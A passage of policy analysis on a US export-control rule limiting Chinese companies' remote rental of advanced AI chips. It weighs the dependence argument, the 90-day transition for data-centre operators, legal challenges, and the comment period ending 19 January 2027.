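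Chan's point also bears on the argument, long made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing its own. The argument applies even better to rentals, because a customer that gets used to renting can lose its access overnight. But China restricts imports of American chips to avoid that dependence, and a customer keeps any model it trained on rented chips after the rental ends. Letting Chinese companies rent small amounts of computing power seems reasonable, but the case for letting them rent tens of thousands of the newest chips seems weak.

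Data-centre companies object more specifically to the timing. Some signed contracts and borrowed money when the rentals were legal, and they now have 90 days to get permission to continue. Supporters can reply that Congress had been debating remote access since at least 2024 and that nobody could count on the old opinions for ever. This reply is fair for contracts signed in mid-2026, but less fair for a data centre built in 2023. BIS could have solved most of the problem by letting operators continue while their applications were pending.

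A company challenging the rule in court could cite Lawler's bill as evidence that BIS needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. BIS could answer that it has regulated the hardware and its end use, which the Export Control Reform Act already allows. The Act also exempts export controls from the usual route for suing an agency, and the challenger would have to overcome that exemption.

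Commenting on the rule is easier than suing over it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can amend the rule afterwards, but existing rental businesses will have to decide what to do before they know whether BIS will amend it.
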